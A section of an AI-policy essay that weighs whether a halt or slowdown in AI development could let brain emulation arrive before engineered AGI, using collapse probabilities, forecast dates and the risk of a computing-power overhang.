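### What a halt would have to achieve

The effect of such a halt would depend on when it began. If governments stopped AI development just after the first AGI but let scientists use that AGI, emulation might take about a year. If they stopped it today, scientists would have to work with existing tools, and Schons's optimistic date for emulation is more than 20 years away. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 95% chance of lasting one year but only a 36% chance of lasting 20.

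Spending on emulation in advance would not help much with the shorter halt. The writer estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months of a 12-month project. Those nine days matter only if the halt would have collapsed during them. If *h* is the chance of collapse per month, the probability of this happening is roughly 0.3h × exp(−12h), which reaches a maximum of about 0.9% when *h* is 1/12.

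The 2026 calls to slow AI development make some restraint easier to imagine, but slowing down is very different from stopping for decades. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system is October 2032, about six years away. If governments and companies halved the pace of progress, engineered AGI would arrive in about 2038, still roughly a decade before Schons's optimistic date for emulation. For the two dates to match, they would have to cut the pace to about a quarter of today's and keep it there for more than 20 years.

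A slowdown would matter more if AGI is otherwise due around 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects. Halving the pace would then delay AGI until the 2070s, later than the median date for emulation in Sandberg's model. So people who expect AGI to take a long time have the best reason to think a slowdown could change which route arrives first.

The rules would also have to allow emulation. A ban on large computing clusters or better AI tools would slow both routes. Governments would have to decide whether a human mind running on a computer counted as the kind of AI they had banned.

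If a halt restricted AI research but not chip production, Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning implies that unused computing power would build up for as long as the halt lasted, and that whoever broke it could run far more copies of a new AI than would have been possible at the start. In 2010, Sandberg considered slowing chip improvement as a safeguard, but he doubted that anyone would want to do it.
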